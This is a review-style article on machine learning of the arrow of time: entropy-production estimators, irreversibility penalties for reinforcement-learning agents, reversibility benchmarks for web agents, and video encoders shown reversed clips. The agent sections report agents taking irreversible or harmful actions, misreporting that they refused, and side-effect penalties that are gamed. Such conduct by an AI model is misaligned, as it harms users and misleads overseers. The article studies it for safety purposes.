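At very low temperatures, the spin chain in a changing field is strongly irreversible. Logistic regression then classified every film correctly, but the work implied by its output did not match the real work because it had learned a different cue. All the spins flip almost at once when the field reverses, but at a different time in forward films than in backward films, so the classifier could get the answer from the direction of the spins midway through the film.

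This happens because the films from which a network could learn about work are the ones whose direction is uncertain. Suppose that the true ℓ of a film is 20. A network that outputs 20 gets an average training penalty of about 0.00000004, and one that outputs 10 gets about 0.00005. Both are negligible compared with the 0.69 for a coin toss, so training does almost nothing to correct the second network. Any feature that separates the two groups gives a low penalty, and the network tends to learn whichever is easiest.

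Almost every film with a visible arrow of time that shows ordinary objects falls into this easy class. In the billiards simulation of Wei and colleagues, for example, balls with friction never speed up on their own, so ℓ is infinite for every film that shows them slowing. More films of this kind would therefore not show which feature their network had learned.

### Training a network to measure entropy production

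The average of ℓ equals entropy production in a fully observed steady process, so researchers can also train a network to measure entropy production. Earlier methods, such as those in *Estimating dissipation from single stationary trajectories* (2010), compared the statistics of short sequences with those of their reversals. Counting sequences works for a few discrete states but becomes impractical for many continuous variables, because the same sequence almost never occurs twice.

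Kim and colleagues replaced the counting with a network that takes two successive states, a and b, and outputs a number h(a, b). They also ran it with the states swapped and used the difference as the score of the step:

s(a, b) = h(a, b) − h(b, a)

Swapping the states changes the sign of this score, whatever the network has learned. The true entropy production of a step has the same property, so the network doesn't have to discover it from data. Training then maximizes the average of

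s − exp(−s)

over the steps that actually occurred, in their true order. The first term favours high scores. The exponential term makes it very costly to give a strongly negative score to a step that then occurs. Since the score of each step also fixes the score of its reverse, the network can only give a step a high score if its reverse is rare.

The ring of three states from the first section shows why this works. Let s be the score of a clockwise step, so that an anticlockwise step scores −s. Clockwise steps make up 3/4 of the record, so the training average is

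3/4 × (s − exp(−s)) + 1/4 × (−s − exp(s))

This equals −1 when s is 0, about −0.45 when s is 1.1, and about −0.95 when s is 2. Setting its derivative to zero gives 3/4 × (1 + exp(−s)) = 1/4 × (1 + exp(s)), so exp(s) = 3. The best score is therefore ln 3, or about 1.1, which is the true log-likelihood ratio of a clockwise step. Kim's team proved that the best score equals the true log-likelihood ratio for any pair of states in a steady process. A classifier trained on direction labels has the same optimum, but the two methods treat errors differently during training.

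They tested the estimator on a row of beads joined by springs. Each bead sits in surroundings at its own temperature, from hot at one end to cold at the other, so heat flows along the row while the beads only jiggle in place. They trained the network on simulated runs in which the coldest surroundings were at a tenth of the temperature of the hottest, then compared its scores on new runs with an exact solution. The step-by-step scores fitted the true entropy production with an R² of 0.993 for two beads and 0.966 for five, where 1 is a perfect fit. For rows of 64 and 128 beads, the estimated average rate of entropy production was off by more than 10%, although the step-by-step scores still correlated with the true values.

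This is a more demanding test than accuracy because the network had to estimate correctly how irreversible each step was, including the many steps that could easily have happened in reverse.

### When the reverse step never appears

These estimators also become less accurate when irreversibility is strong. Kim and colleagues also trained their network on the particle in a switching force field, this time with the switch visible. The particle hops between three positions, and hops against the field become rarer as the field gets stronger. With a record of a million steps, the estimates were good up to a field strength of 8 in units of thermal energy. Between 8 and 14, the record held too few hops against the field, so the network overfitted and its estimates were too low. Above 14, one kind of hop against the field was more likely than not to be missing from the record, and the estimate diverged.

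Kwon and Baek (2023), in *α-divergence improves the entropy production estimation via machine learning*, traced part of the problem to the exponential in the training objective. A rare step with a score of −10 contributes exp(10), or about 22,000, so the result depends heavily on whether the data include a few such steps. They proposed a family of objectives with the same optimum but a weaker exponential. In the version that worked best, the same step contributes in proportion to exp(5), or about 148. This made the estimates more reliable on all three test systems, which were two beads at different temperatures, a particle driven in circles and a particle driven along a bumpy track.

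A better objective uses the rare steps in a record well but can't supply missing ones. If ℓ is 20 for some step, the reverse step is about 500 million times rarer. Testing on held-out data, as Vodret and colleagues do, guards against overfitting but doesn't supply the missing steps either. Diamant and Ariel (2026), in *Perspective*, explain that this difficulty is general because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, and sequences are even harder to sample than single states. Any practical method therefore relies on assumptions about the data. They write that simple methods for measuring entropy production "remain a central challenge".

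The assumptions a neural network gets from its design and training can lead it to produce a plausible number for a quantity that has no finite value. Ji and colleagues ran their direction classifier on simulated wave patterns that follow a deterministic rule, so no step occurs in reverse and the true entropy production is infinite. The classifier still gave finite estimates. With few features, these dropped sharply when the waves turned chaotic, because the classifier could no longer pick out the one-way motion. The drop is a useful sign that the pattern has changed, but it doesn't measure a fall in entropy production. Diamant and Ariel make a similar point about entropy estimates, which can reveal a transition because a method's assumptions fail differently on each side of it.

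### From known positions to pictures

All the bead experiments so far gave the network the beads' positions. In *Attaining entropy production and dissipation maps from Brownian movies via neural networks*, Bae, Kim and Jeong (2021) instead gave the network films in which each bead appears as a blurred spot. They kept the antisymmetric score and the training objective but used a convolutional network. For two beads, the scores fitted the true entropy production almost as well as before, with an R² of 0.99.

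Their network also showed where in the image the entropy production came from. Its score is a sum over positions in the image, so the researchers could map each position's share. They tested the maps on a film of four beads in a row, with invisible springs joining only the first two and the last two. The map was bright between the beads in each pair and dark between the pairs, as the flow of heat requires. On simulated networks of up to 100 elastic nodes, the estimated total entropy production was always more than 80% of the true value.

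Wei and colleagues had drawn similar maps for natural video, but they could only judge by eye whether the highlighted regions made sense. Here the correct map is known, so comparing against it would reveal if a network had reached the right total from the wrong part of the picture.

Ji and colleagues also looked for the features of a system's motion that carry its irreversibility. Their network described each state with a short list of numbers and judged direction only from those. For 16 beads, a list of two numbers revealed a circulating flow that accounted for a quarter of the total entropy production. The two strongest features from principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps whatever varies most, were a worse guide to the irreversible flow. A compact description can therefore reproduce most of what a system looks like and still lose much of its arrow of time, which matters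 for any model trained to reconstruct or predict what it is shown.

### An experiment on spins in diamond

*Machine learning the arrow of time in solid-state spins* (Meng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements from a real quantum device instead of simulations. The experiment uses ten spins at a defect in a diamond, one belonging to an electron and nine to nearby carbon nuclei. In the forward process, the electron starts cold and the nuclei start hot. The electron interacts with each nucleus in turn, and the researchers then measure every spin as 0 or 1. After four rounds, a film has five columns of ten digits, one column for the starting state and one for each round.

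The interaction is reversible on its own. The entropy comes from the measurements, because each one forces the spins into definite states and destroys the quantum relations between them. The reverse process starts from the mixed state in which the forward process ended and applies the opposite interaction between measurements. As before, the researchers played the films of the reverse process backwards.

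The researchers built 45,000 films of each kind by chaining together single rounds measured from many starting states, matching the result of each round to the start of the next. They did not record whole films continuously because readout disturbs these spins. The chained films should have the same statistics as continuous ones, since after an ideal measurement only the result affects what comes next.

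A convolutional network classified the direction of new films correctly 92% of the time. An algorithm that sorts films into two groups by similarity, without labels, separated them with 90.6% accuracy. When the researchers trained the network on simulated films in which measurement leaves the spins undisturbed, its accuracy fell to about 50%. They take this as evidence that the network detected the irreversibility of measurement.

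The sorting algorithm's success suggests that the films differ in some very simple way, and the experiment's design suggests that the difference is in how they begin. Forward films start with a cold electron among hot nuclei, while backward films look much the same throughout because the reverse process starts close to maximum entropy and stays there. At the temperatures the researchers set, the electron starts in its lower-energy state in 88% of forward films. If the energy ends up evenly spread over the ten spins, the electron starts in that state in about 20% of backward films, and guessing a film's direction from the electron's starting state alone would be right about 84% of the time.

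In the ideal version of the experiment, no classifier could beat that. Each round is as probable in the forward process as its opposite is in the reverse process, so the rounds cancel out of ℓ, and only the first and last columns matter. Once the energy is evenly spread, the last column gives only the total energy, which the first column already shows. The network's 92% therefore suggests that it also used effects of noise and imperfect operations. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that these make the device depart from the ideal.

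A cold electron among hot nuclei is a real sign of low entropy, so it is not a shortcut like the black borders in online video. But a network can use it without following the flow of heat. The simulation without disturbance cannot rule this out, because its reverse process retraces the forward one. Its films therefore also begin with a cold electron when played backwards, and the cue disappears along with the irreversibility. A better check would remove the first column from the measured films and see how much accuracy falls.

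The researchers also trained a diffusion model, which generates new data by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. They specified the direction to generate and used the model to produce 90,000 films. On average, energy and entropy changed over these films much as they had in the experiment, and the generated states matched the measured ones with a fidelity of about 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

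These comparisons treat each time step separately. A model could get the mix of states right at every step and still put states in a sequence that cannot occur. In the ideal experiment, the total energy of the spins stays constant throughout a film. Comparing how many generated and measured films break this rule would therefore test whether the model had learned how one state leads to the next.

### When a classifier represents entropy production

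First, the films must come from a process for which the log-likelihood ratio gives entropy production, such as a fully observed process in a steady state or the guessing game with its equilibrium starting points.

The classifier's score must also match the true value for each film, across a range that includes films whose direction is uncertain. The networks for the spin chains and the beads largely met this standard in the moderately irreversible cases, but the classifier with 100% accuracy on the cold spin chain did not. Nobody has published this comparison for the diamond experiment.

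Even a close match doesn't show how the network computes the score. In any one system, entropy production is correlated with visible features such as lag, slowing or the timing of a flip, and a network could track those instead. Testing it on cases where the usual correlation fails, such as the ball on a ramp, would show which it tracks. Seif's and Kim's teams tested their networks on new films of the same systems they had trained on. Their results therefore support the claim that the networks compute the right quantity for those systems, but not that they learned entropy production as a general concept.

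An experimenter could apply the same standard to a video encoder by rendering films of bouncing or damped objects with adjustable random jostling. With enough jostling, some films would be almost as likely in reverse as forward, and ℓ would be known exactly for each one. The experimenter could then test whether a probe on the frozen encoder predicts ℓ on films with a new object shape or slope. If the probe succeeded only when the objects were slowing down, the encoder's features would carry information about speed but not dissipation.

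## Agents that learn which changes cannot be undone

Unlike a classifier applied to film, an agent can affect the events it observes, so predicting whether an action can be undone would be useful. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, and a trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through. Trajectories, like film, record the order of events, and researchers have used them to train networks to recognise irreversible changes without labels.

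### A potential that rises with time

Rahaman and colleagues represent the arrow of time as one number for each state s, the h-potential h(s), which should be larger in states that tend to come later. A room with broken vases should have a higher h than the same room with whole ones. Training maximizes

average of [h(next state) − h(state)] + λ × regularizer

over the recorded steps. Without the second term, the network could increase the first one forever by scaling h up. The regularizer prevents this by penalizing either the square of h or the square of each change in h, and λ sets its weight.

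For small systems with known probabilities, the researchers solved the problem exactly. If the penalty is on the square of h, then h(s) is proportional to the probability of being in s at the end of a trajectory minus the probability of being there at the start. What happens in between does not affect h. In a chain that always runs through states 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, states 2 and 3 get the same h, although the step between them is irreversible too. Penalizing the changes in h fixes this by spacing the four states evenly.

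The difference in h between two states, η(s → s′) = h(s′) − h(s), is their directed reachability. It is positive if s′ tends to follow s more often than s follows s′. Since η is a difference, it adds up along a trajectory, so the η for breaking two vases should be the sum of the values for breaking each one. Two states with no route between them can have the same h, so an η of zero does not show that a change is reversible.

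To discourage irreversible steps, Rahaman's team subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

new reward = reward − β × max(η, 0)

Steps that raise h cost the agent something, steps that lower it cost nothing, and β sets the price.

### Vases, boxes and tomatoes

The main test uses a 7 × 7 grid in which each cell holds a vase with probability 1/2. A vase disappears when the agent enters its cell. The researchers trained a network on 4,096 trajectories of 128 steps, all from an agent that moved at random. On a new trajectory, h stayed flat while the agent crossed empty cells and jumped whenever it broke a vase. The jumps were roughly equal in height, so h was in effect a count of broken vases.

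The researchers then added distractions. A patch of random noise, redrawn at each step, made η noisier but left the jumps clearly visible. A clock had more effect because the network used it, so h also rose by a constant amount at every step, though most of the jumps still stood out. The training objective rewards this, since a clock is a perfect guide to temporal order. But h can therefore rise with anything that accumulates, such as dust or entries in a log file, even if the accumulation doesn't affect what the agent can do later.

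To test the penalty, they trained an agent to reach a goal within 30 steps. It earned one point for each step towards the goal and lost four whenever η reached 5,000. It broke fewer vases than an agent without the penalty but also reached the goal less often. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because the researchers did not ensure that the goal could be reached without breaking a vase. The threshold also depended on human knowledge. The scale of h is arbitrary, so somebody had to see that the jumps matched broken vases and choose a number that separated those jumps from the background.

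Sokoban, a puzzle game, is a harder case. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one push can make a level unsolvable. After h was trained on random play, it rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall and stayed flat when the agent pushed one across open floor. A random sample from the 200 largest increases in 8,000 steps also showed boxes being pushed against walls. On one map, the agent later got a box away from the wall, and h fell again. A box against a wall is often but not always stuck, so h may track whether a box is touching a wall rather than whether it is stuck.

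In another grid, every cell holds a tomato plant that loses 2% of its full moisture per step. The agent restores a plant to 100% by standing on it, but a plant that dries out completely dies permanently. h rose as the plants dried, and when the agent watered one, h fell by an amount that closely followed the moisture gained. The researchers used these drops in h to reward watering. The result is less convincing as evidence that h measures irreversibility. Drying is reversible until the plant dies, but h still rose during drying because an agent wandering at random can't keep up with 49 plants. The test compares h with moisture gained, so it doesn't show whether a plant's death raised h more than ordinary drying.

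The other experiments use simple physical systems. In one, random forces push a car around in a valley. With friction, h was highest when the car was at rest at the bottom, and when the car was stationary, −h roughly followed the height of the ground. Without friction, h was about ten times smaller and carried no useful information. For a damped pendulum under random pushes, h was likewise high around the position where it hangs still.

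The last system, a particle moving randomly in a bowl-shaped potential, has a known arrow of time because the free energy of the particle's distribution can only fall. The researchers averaged h over many particles at each moment, reversed the sign, and chose the scale and offset that best matched the free energy. The agreement was good but imperfect. Two curves that both fall and level off can look alike fairly easily after such a fit, so this is only modest evidence that h had captured the free energy.

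### No potential for a steady state

These environments all start away from their long-run condition. The vases begin whole, for example, and the plants begin wet. A short calculation shows what happens without such a start. In a steady state, the probability p(s) of finding the process in state s is the same at every step, so for any function h

average of h(next state) = Σ p(s) h(s) = average of h(state)

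average of [h(next state) − h(state)] = 0

The first part of the training objective is then zero for any h, leaving only the regularizer, which favours a constant h. Rahaman and colleagues derive a constant h for processes that start in equilibrium when the regularizer penalizes the square of h. The calculation extends their result to regularizers that penalize changes in h.

The three-state ring from the first section circulates in a detectable direction, but its potential h is flat because the ring is in a steady state. The potential responds to changes over time in how common each state is, and in a steady state these frequencies stay constant. A process with a flat h can therefore still produce entropy.

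Everyday damage can go undetected in the same way. If a café breaks five glasses a week and buys five new ones, the number of whole glasses falls as often as it rises. A potential trained on that number would be flat, even though breaking a glass cannot be undone.

The result also depends on whose behaviour produced the data. In the records of the pottery repairer from the first section, h would be higher for whole vases than for broken ones, so an agent with the penalty above would be penalised for mending a vase but not for breaking one. Rahaman's team considered averaging over all possible policies, since very few of them mend vases, but this is infeasible in any interesting environment. They used a random policy instead, because random actions won't repair anything. But a random agent rarely gets to places that take skill to reach, so the network learns little about them.

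### Which of two observations came first

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2021) replaces the potential with a classifier that predicts which of two observations came first. The researchers train this network on pairs from the same trajectory, no more than a set number of steps apart. Precedence is their term for the probability that one state comes before another.

To judge an action that leads from state A to state B, Grinsztajn and colleagues take pairs of visits to A and B and measure the share in which A comes after B. If the agent never returns to A, this share is zero. If it goes back and forth indefinitely, the share approaches one half. Suppose that from B the agent has a 50% chance of returning to A, where it repeats the action, and otherwise ends up in a state from which it can't return. Pooled over many trajectories, A comes after B in one third of the pairs.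 Grinsztajn and colleagues proved that the chance of return under the policy that gathered the data is at most twice this share, so a share near zero means the agent rarely returns.

The agent can use the estimate in two ways. In reversibility-aware exploration, the agent receives a penalty for a step if the classifier gives a high probability that the step is irreversible. In reversibility-aware control, a filter rejects any action with an estimated reversibility below a threshold, and the agent has to choose another. The filter must work before the action is taken, so a second network learns to predict the estimate from the current state and the proposed action.

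The researchers first tried the penalty in Cartpole, where an agent moves a cart to balance a pole. They removed the usual reward, a point for every step that the pole stays up, and left only the penalty for irreversible steps. The agent still learned to balance the pole for all 200 steps, the highest possible score, because a pole that has tipped too far doesn't come back up.

In Turf, a small grid world, the agent has to reach a goal and spoils any grass it steps on. An ordinary agent cut across the grass, while one with a penalty for irreversible actions kept to the stone path. On a set of 1,000 Sokoban levels, the penalty helped a standard agent learn faster and solve all of them. An agent that explores at random keeps getting boxes stuck, after which nothing it tries can solve the level, and the penalty steers it away from moves that cause this.

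In a version of Cartpole that lasts up to 50,000 steps, the filter kept the pole up even when it was filtering random actions. In Turf, it prevented all damage to the grass. But if the threshold is too strict, the filter can reject every useful action and leave the agent stuck.

In Cartpole and Turf, the irreversible change is also the bad one, so an agent can avoid it. In Sokoban, solving a level can require irreversible pushes, such as moving a box into its final corner. The penalty for irreversible moves still works there because the reward for solving the level can outweigh it.

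Because this method compares pairs, it can detect an arrow of time that no potential can represent. *There Is No Turning Back* includes a ring of three states in which each state tends to come before the next. A potential h would have to rise at every step around the ring and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

However, the answer depends on how far apart the two observations are. In the ring that steps clockwise with probability 3/4, suppose state B is one step clockwise from state A. If the classifier receives only observations one step apart, A comes first in 75% of the pairs containing both states. If it receives observations one and two steps apart equally often, A comes first in 50% of those pairs, because two clockwise steps from B also lead to A, often enough to cancel the effect exactly. With no limit on the distance, precedence tends to one half for any two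 states that the process keeps revisiting.

Both answers are correct because the two windows measure different things. An agent on the ring moves in a clear direction but eventually returns to every state, so none of its steps is irreversible in practice. A short window detects direction and may flag steps that the agent could easily undo, while a long window is better at detecting when the agent never returns.

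*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the fixed window for obscuring returns that take a long time. It also criticises the use of a single threshold for a whole environment, because different situations need different thresholds and the threshold must be retuned for each new environment. The paper replaces the classifier with a running estimate of reversibility over an adjustable number of steps, and adds an operation that rolls the environment back after a mistake. This operation is easy in a simulator but unavailable to an agent in a real kitchen.

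Training the classifier alongside the agent, as Grinsztajn's team did, gives it data from places that a random policy would not reach, but its output still depends on how the agent behaves. A mess looks reversible in the trajectories of a skilled agent that always tidies up after itself, and opening a door looks irreversible if the agent never closes one.

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) applies a similar idea to simulated robots that learn without a person constantly resetting them. It trains a classifier to recognise irreversible states, so that a robot can request help when it is stuck. It uses the reversibility-aware exploration method as one of its baselines. Recognising that a robot is already stuck is a more modest goal than predicting that it will get stuck, but it can reduce the time the robot spends on useless attempts.

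### Comparing what the agent can still reach

An older approach is based on which states the agent could still reach. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the average of γ^N under the best possible policy, where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is 1 or slightly less. When γ is 1, R is the highest achievable probability of getting from x to y, and a smaller γ makes slow routes count for less.

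The penalty compares the current state with a baseline, a state that the world could otherwise have been in:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The agent receives a penalty for every state that has become harder to reach than it would have been from the baseline. Measuring reachability under the best possible policy avoids the pottery problem, because the result doesn't depend on what anyone did in the data. If an agent can mend vases, a broken vase is reversible for that agent, though mending it takes time.

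In small gridworlds, an agent penalized for side effects behaves differently depending on the baseline used to measure them. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, eating the sushi counts as damage, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the beginning, the agent leaves the sushi alone. But this second baseline can fail when the agent's job is to rescue a vase from the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so some versions of the penalty lead the agent to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

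The best baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only, including the later consequences. With this baseline, relative reachability performed near-optimally in the sushi, vase and box environments. In the box environment, which resembles Sokoban, a short route pushes a box into a corner and a longer one leaves it movable. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, failed in this environment with every baseline because both routes make an exact return impossible and so received the maximum penalty.

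Relative reachability grows with the amount of damage, but it doesn't count every broken vase equally. Suppose a room contains several vases, the agent can break any of them, and γ is 1. Breaking the first vase makes half of all possible states unreachable, because that vase is whole in half of them. Breaking the second makes half of the remaining states unreachable. The total penalty is 0.5 after one vase, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, and the tenth vase adds only about 0.001. Rahaman's potential, by contrast, rose by about the same amount for each vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, which people could help to set.

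Doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline either. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the seat would count as no damage. The method also needs a model that predicts what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and it compares every pair of states, which is impractical beyond small grids. In these experiments, the researchers supplied a perfect model for the baseline. They also tried eight strengths for each penalty and kept the one that performed best by a standard hidden from the agent.

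The two methods based on temporal order need no baseline, but without one they penalize a change regardless of who caused it. If sushi disappears for good in the training data, an agent could avoid the penalty for the person's meal by removing the dish from the belt.

### Web and phone agents that predict whether an action is reversible

A language model that operates a website has read descriptions of many actions and their consequences, so it doesn't have to learn from its own trajectories that deleting an account may be irreversible. But it still has to recognise which actions on the current page have such consequences. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) built *WebGuard*, the largest test of this ability for web agents. Trained annotators explored 193 real websites and labelled 4,939 actions. "Safe" actions have trivial effects, such as typing a review without posting it. "Low" actions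 have minor, reversible consequences for the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart. "High" actions have significant or irreversible consequences, such as deleting an account or sending an email.

The model sees the page and the proposed action and predicts the label. Without special training, leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, averaged less than 60% accuracy. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that reads screenshots, on 1,982 of the labelled actions. Its average accuracy rose from 37% to 80%, and the share of high-risk actions it caught rose from 20% to 76%. The improvement varied with how familiar the test websites were.

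| Source of the test actions | Accuracy before and after training | High-risk actions caught before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Websites that also appear in training | 39%, 87% | 20%, 83% |
| New websites in familiar fields | 43%, 88% | 21%, 90% |
| Little-visited websites | 27%, 85% | 14%, 86% |
| New fields (social and entertainment) | 38%, 75% | 22%, 67% |

On websites from new fields, the trained model caught two-thirds of the high-risk actions. GPT-4o-mini, without special training, caught 66% of them in one set-up, although its overall accuracy in that set-up was only 46%. Much of the trained model's advantage in new fields therefore comes from sorting the less serious actions correctly.

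These are the strongest results for web agents, but the "high" label mixes irreversibility with importance. Scheduling a test drive is high-risk in this scheme, though most people could cancel it with a phone call. A model could do well by learning which actions people consider serious, without representing what it would take to reverse them.

The errors also suggest that the models relied on wording. They often marked a "Checkout" button as high-risk, although clicking it may only open the next page of the order. They did the same with the intermediate steps of a passport application, where nothing is final until the user submits the form. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have a poor understanding of how actions change a webpage and suggest adding better world models.

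*From Interaction to Impact* (2024) separates reversibility from importance. Its annotators labelled recordings of phone use with one of five descriptions of reversibility, from instantly reversible to irreversible without outside help. In between are actions that take several steps to reverse and those with a time limit, such as retracting a message within two minutes. Ferret-UI, a model trained to understand screens, classified 67% of the recordings correctly, and GPT-4 with screenshots classified 55% correctly. Most of the recordings came from collections dominated by browsing and searching, so a model might score well by favouring the most common answer.

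People found the question difficult too. The first two annotators agreed on reversibility in only 55.5% of cases, compared with 95% for the overall importance of the action. A third person settled the disagreements. The 67% score therefore measures agreement with uncertain labels.

The difficulty is partly that "undo" can mean several things. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a post fails the last condition if an outsider has already read it.

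Their experiments with files and databases show a further problem. Suppose an agent edits a file, a colleague adds a paragraph, and the agent then restores its saved copy. This returns the file to its original state but deletes the colleague's paragraph. The agent makes the same mistake in the sushi example, where it also treats the starting state as the right one and erases what somebody else has done since.

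The team sorted 536 software tools into five classes, from those that only read information to those whose effects nobody can undo. Sufi then reviewed a selection. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the original class and 67 were higher. The review was not independent, because Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, which may not be clear from the tool's name and description.

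*WebOperator* (2025) uses a simpler rule in a web agent that explores many sequences of actions. The agent treats scrolling or opening a menu as safe because these actions change only the temporary state of a page, and it treats submitting a form as destructive because that changes stored data. This rule separates lasting changes from temporary ones, which is easier than predicting whether a change is reversible. For example, a saved language setting persists, but changing it back takes a few seconds.

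### Noticing before acting

An agent that can correctly label an action as irreversible may still take it. *SEAM* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that operate a computer through its screen: they could recognise harm but did not reliably avoid it. In every run of one set of tasks, an agent using a DeepSeek model opened a page containing the fact that made an action harmful before it had to decide whether to confirm the action. It still confirmed it in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on the task's design. The test concerns harm in general, so it doesn't isolate irreversibility.

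A cleaner design keeps the situation the same and changes only whether the action is reversible. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) used this design to test 13 agents whose tools gave them incomplete information. With one kind of incomplete information, four agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible, so they took some account of reversibility. With another kind, three agents acted 29 to 38 points more often when the action was reversible.

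The same experiments show that an agent may mention a problem too late. In one condition, two items matched the user's request, and the agent could cancel one of them. Of the runs in which Qwen3.5-27B went ahead with this irreversible cancellation, 63% ended with a message that mentioned the other item. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a more extreme pattern, in which agents carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. A test that checks only the final message could count either case as a success.

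*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether agents can work out that an action is irreversible when its name gives no hint. The agent may read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can prevent the agent from changing the fact it needs to change. Because reading is normally harmless, it is hard to pass this test by associating certain words with danger. The 60 test worlds have exact solutions, so the labels are not in dispute.

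DeepSeek Flash seldom opened the trap record. Two Claude models (Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5), GPT-6 Luna and GPT-4o-mini opened it in 25% to 75% of episodes, which lowered their success rates. The two Claude models and GPT-6 Luna played optimally when reading locked nothing, so the task itself was not too hard for them. After reading a trap record, these three models almost always gave up on the locked change or tried it while stating that it would fail, so they could recognise the lock after triggering it.

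Adding a one-sentence reminder to the rules cut these three models' trap reads by a third to a half. Repeating the reminder on every record prevented most of them, about as many as notes stating what each record would lock did. The models could evidently work out the consequence, but they did so reliably only when prompted at the moment of choice. None of the reminders helped GPT-4o-mini.

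## Video encoders shown reversed clips: V-JEPA and its rivals

Most of the classifiers and agents described so far learned about direction because researchers trained them on it. Video encoders such as V-JEPA learn from ordinary video, without labels marking clips as forward or backward. If such an encoder responds differently to a reversed clip, it has picked up the difference while learning something else. Two experiments in 2026 looked for this effect, one in the encoders' features and one in their prediction errors. Both found a stronger effect in V-JEPA models than in encoders trained by other methods.

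### Three ways to train an encoder

V-JEPA learns by latent prediction. Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, cut each clip of 16 frames, about three seconds, into small patches and hide about 90% of them. The encoder turns the visible patches into features. A second network, the predictor, receives these features and the positions of the hidden patches, and predicts the hidden patches' features. Training minimizes

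average over hidden patches of |predicted features − target features|

A slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the target features from the whole clip. Without a precaution like this, the encoder could bring the loss to zero by giving every patch the same features.

VideoMAE and its successor VideoMAEv2 use pixel reconstruction, in which the network also fills in hidden patches, but with the actual pixels. It therefore has to try to predict even details that are unpredictable. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. A latent predictor can leave such details out of its features.

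Contrastive training compares whole clips. When it uses text, it moves a clip's features closer to those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. This trains the encoder to represent direction only if the captions depend on it. For example, "opening a door" no longer fits when the clip is reversed, while "a man at a door" still does. VideoPrism, an encoder from Google, combines contrastive training with masked prediction.

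Released models differ in training data and training time as well as in these methods, which makes them hard to compare. Bardes and colleagues ran a fairer test by training two encoders on the same two million videos with the same masks, one to predict features and the other to predict pixels. They then trained probes on the frozen encoders to classify actions. On Kinetics, where scenery and objects often reveal the action, the encoder that predicted features scored 73.7% and the one that predicted pixels scored 68.6%. On Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips that depends more on motion, with labels such as "pushing something from left to right", they scored nearly the same, at 66.2% and 66.0%.

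### A score for reversed actions

The first of the 2026 experiments compared released encoders of equal size, with about 300 million parameters each. The researchers trained the same kind of probe on each frozen encoder to name the actions in Something-Something v2, then reversed the test clips and recorded what changed. They summarized the result in the Directional Semantic Coherence Score, or DSCS:

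DSCS = r × (1 − c)

Here c is the cosine similarity between the features of the original and reversed clips, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Among the clips whose predicted action changes on reversal, r is the share whose new action is the opposite of the old one. For example, the probe might label a clip "pushing something from left to right" and its reversal "pulling something from right to left".

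When the test was repeated on kitchen videos shot from a head-mounted camera, V-JEPA 2 had a c of 0.366 and an r of 0.771, meaning that 77.1% of the predictions that changed on reversal switched to the opposite action. Its score was 0.771 × (1 − 0.366), or 0.489. VideoPrism scored only 0.063 because its features hardly changed on reversal and fewer than half of its changed predictions switched to the opposite action.

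The table lists the results for the kitchen films. The last column comes from a separate test in which a linear probe had to distinguish opposite actions on the same object, such as opening and closing a fridge. Chance is 50%.

| Encoder | c | r | DSCS | Opposite actions told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 0.367 | 0.798 | 0.505 | 68% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.366 | 0.771 | 0.489 | 66% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.482 | 0.811 | 0.420 | 63% |
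| VideoMAEv2 | 0.565 | 0.609 | 0.265 | 57% |
| VideoPrism | 0.851 | 0.425 | 0.063 | 61% |

On Something-Something v2, the V-JEPA models scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and 9 times as high as VideoPrism. The amount of training data doesn't seem to explain the gap. The original V-JEPA was trained on about two million clips and V-JEPA 2 on 22 million, yet reversal changed their features by about the same amount on both collections. The researchers concluded that the encoders' sensitivity to direction comes from the training method.

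### Pushing, pulling and tearing

A reversed film of a hand pushing a cup to the right looks like an ordinary film of a hand pulling a cup to the left, so it may not show which way time is running. This pair still gets full credit on the DSCS because the probe's answer changes to the opposite action. The encoder has represented the order of events, which is enough to tell a push from a pull without representing irreversibility. *Chirality in Action* (2025) calls such opposite pairs "chiral", after molecules that are mirror images of each other, and uses them to test awareness of time.

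The score is biased against irreversible events. "Tearing something into two pieces" is also one of the labels, but nobody can film two pieces of paper joining themselves together. If the list of opposites has no entry for tearing, the score treats any change in the probe's answer as incoherent, no matter how well the encoder detects that the reversed event is impossible.

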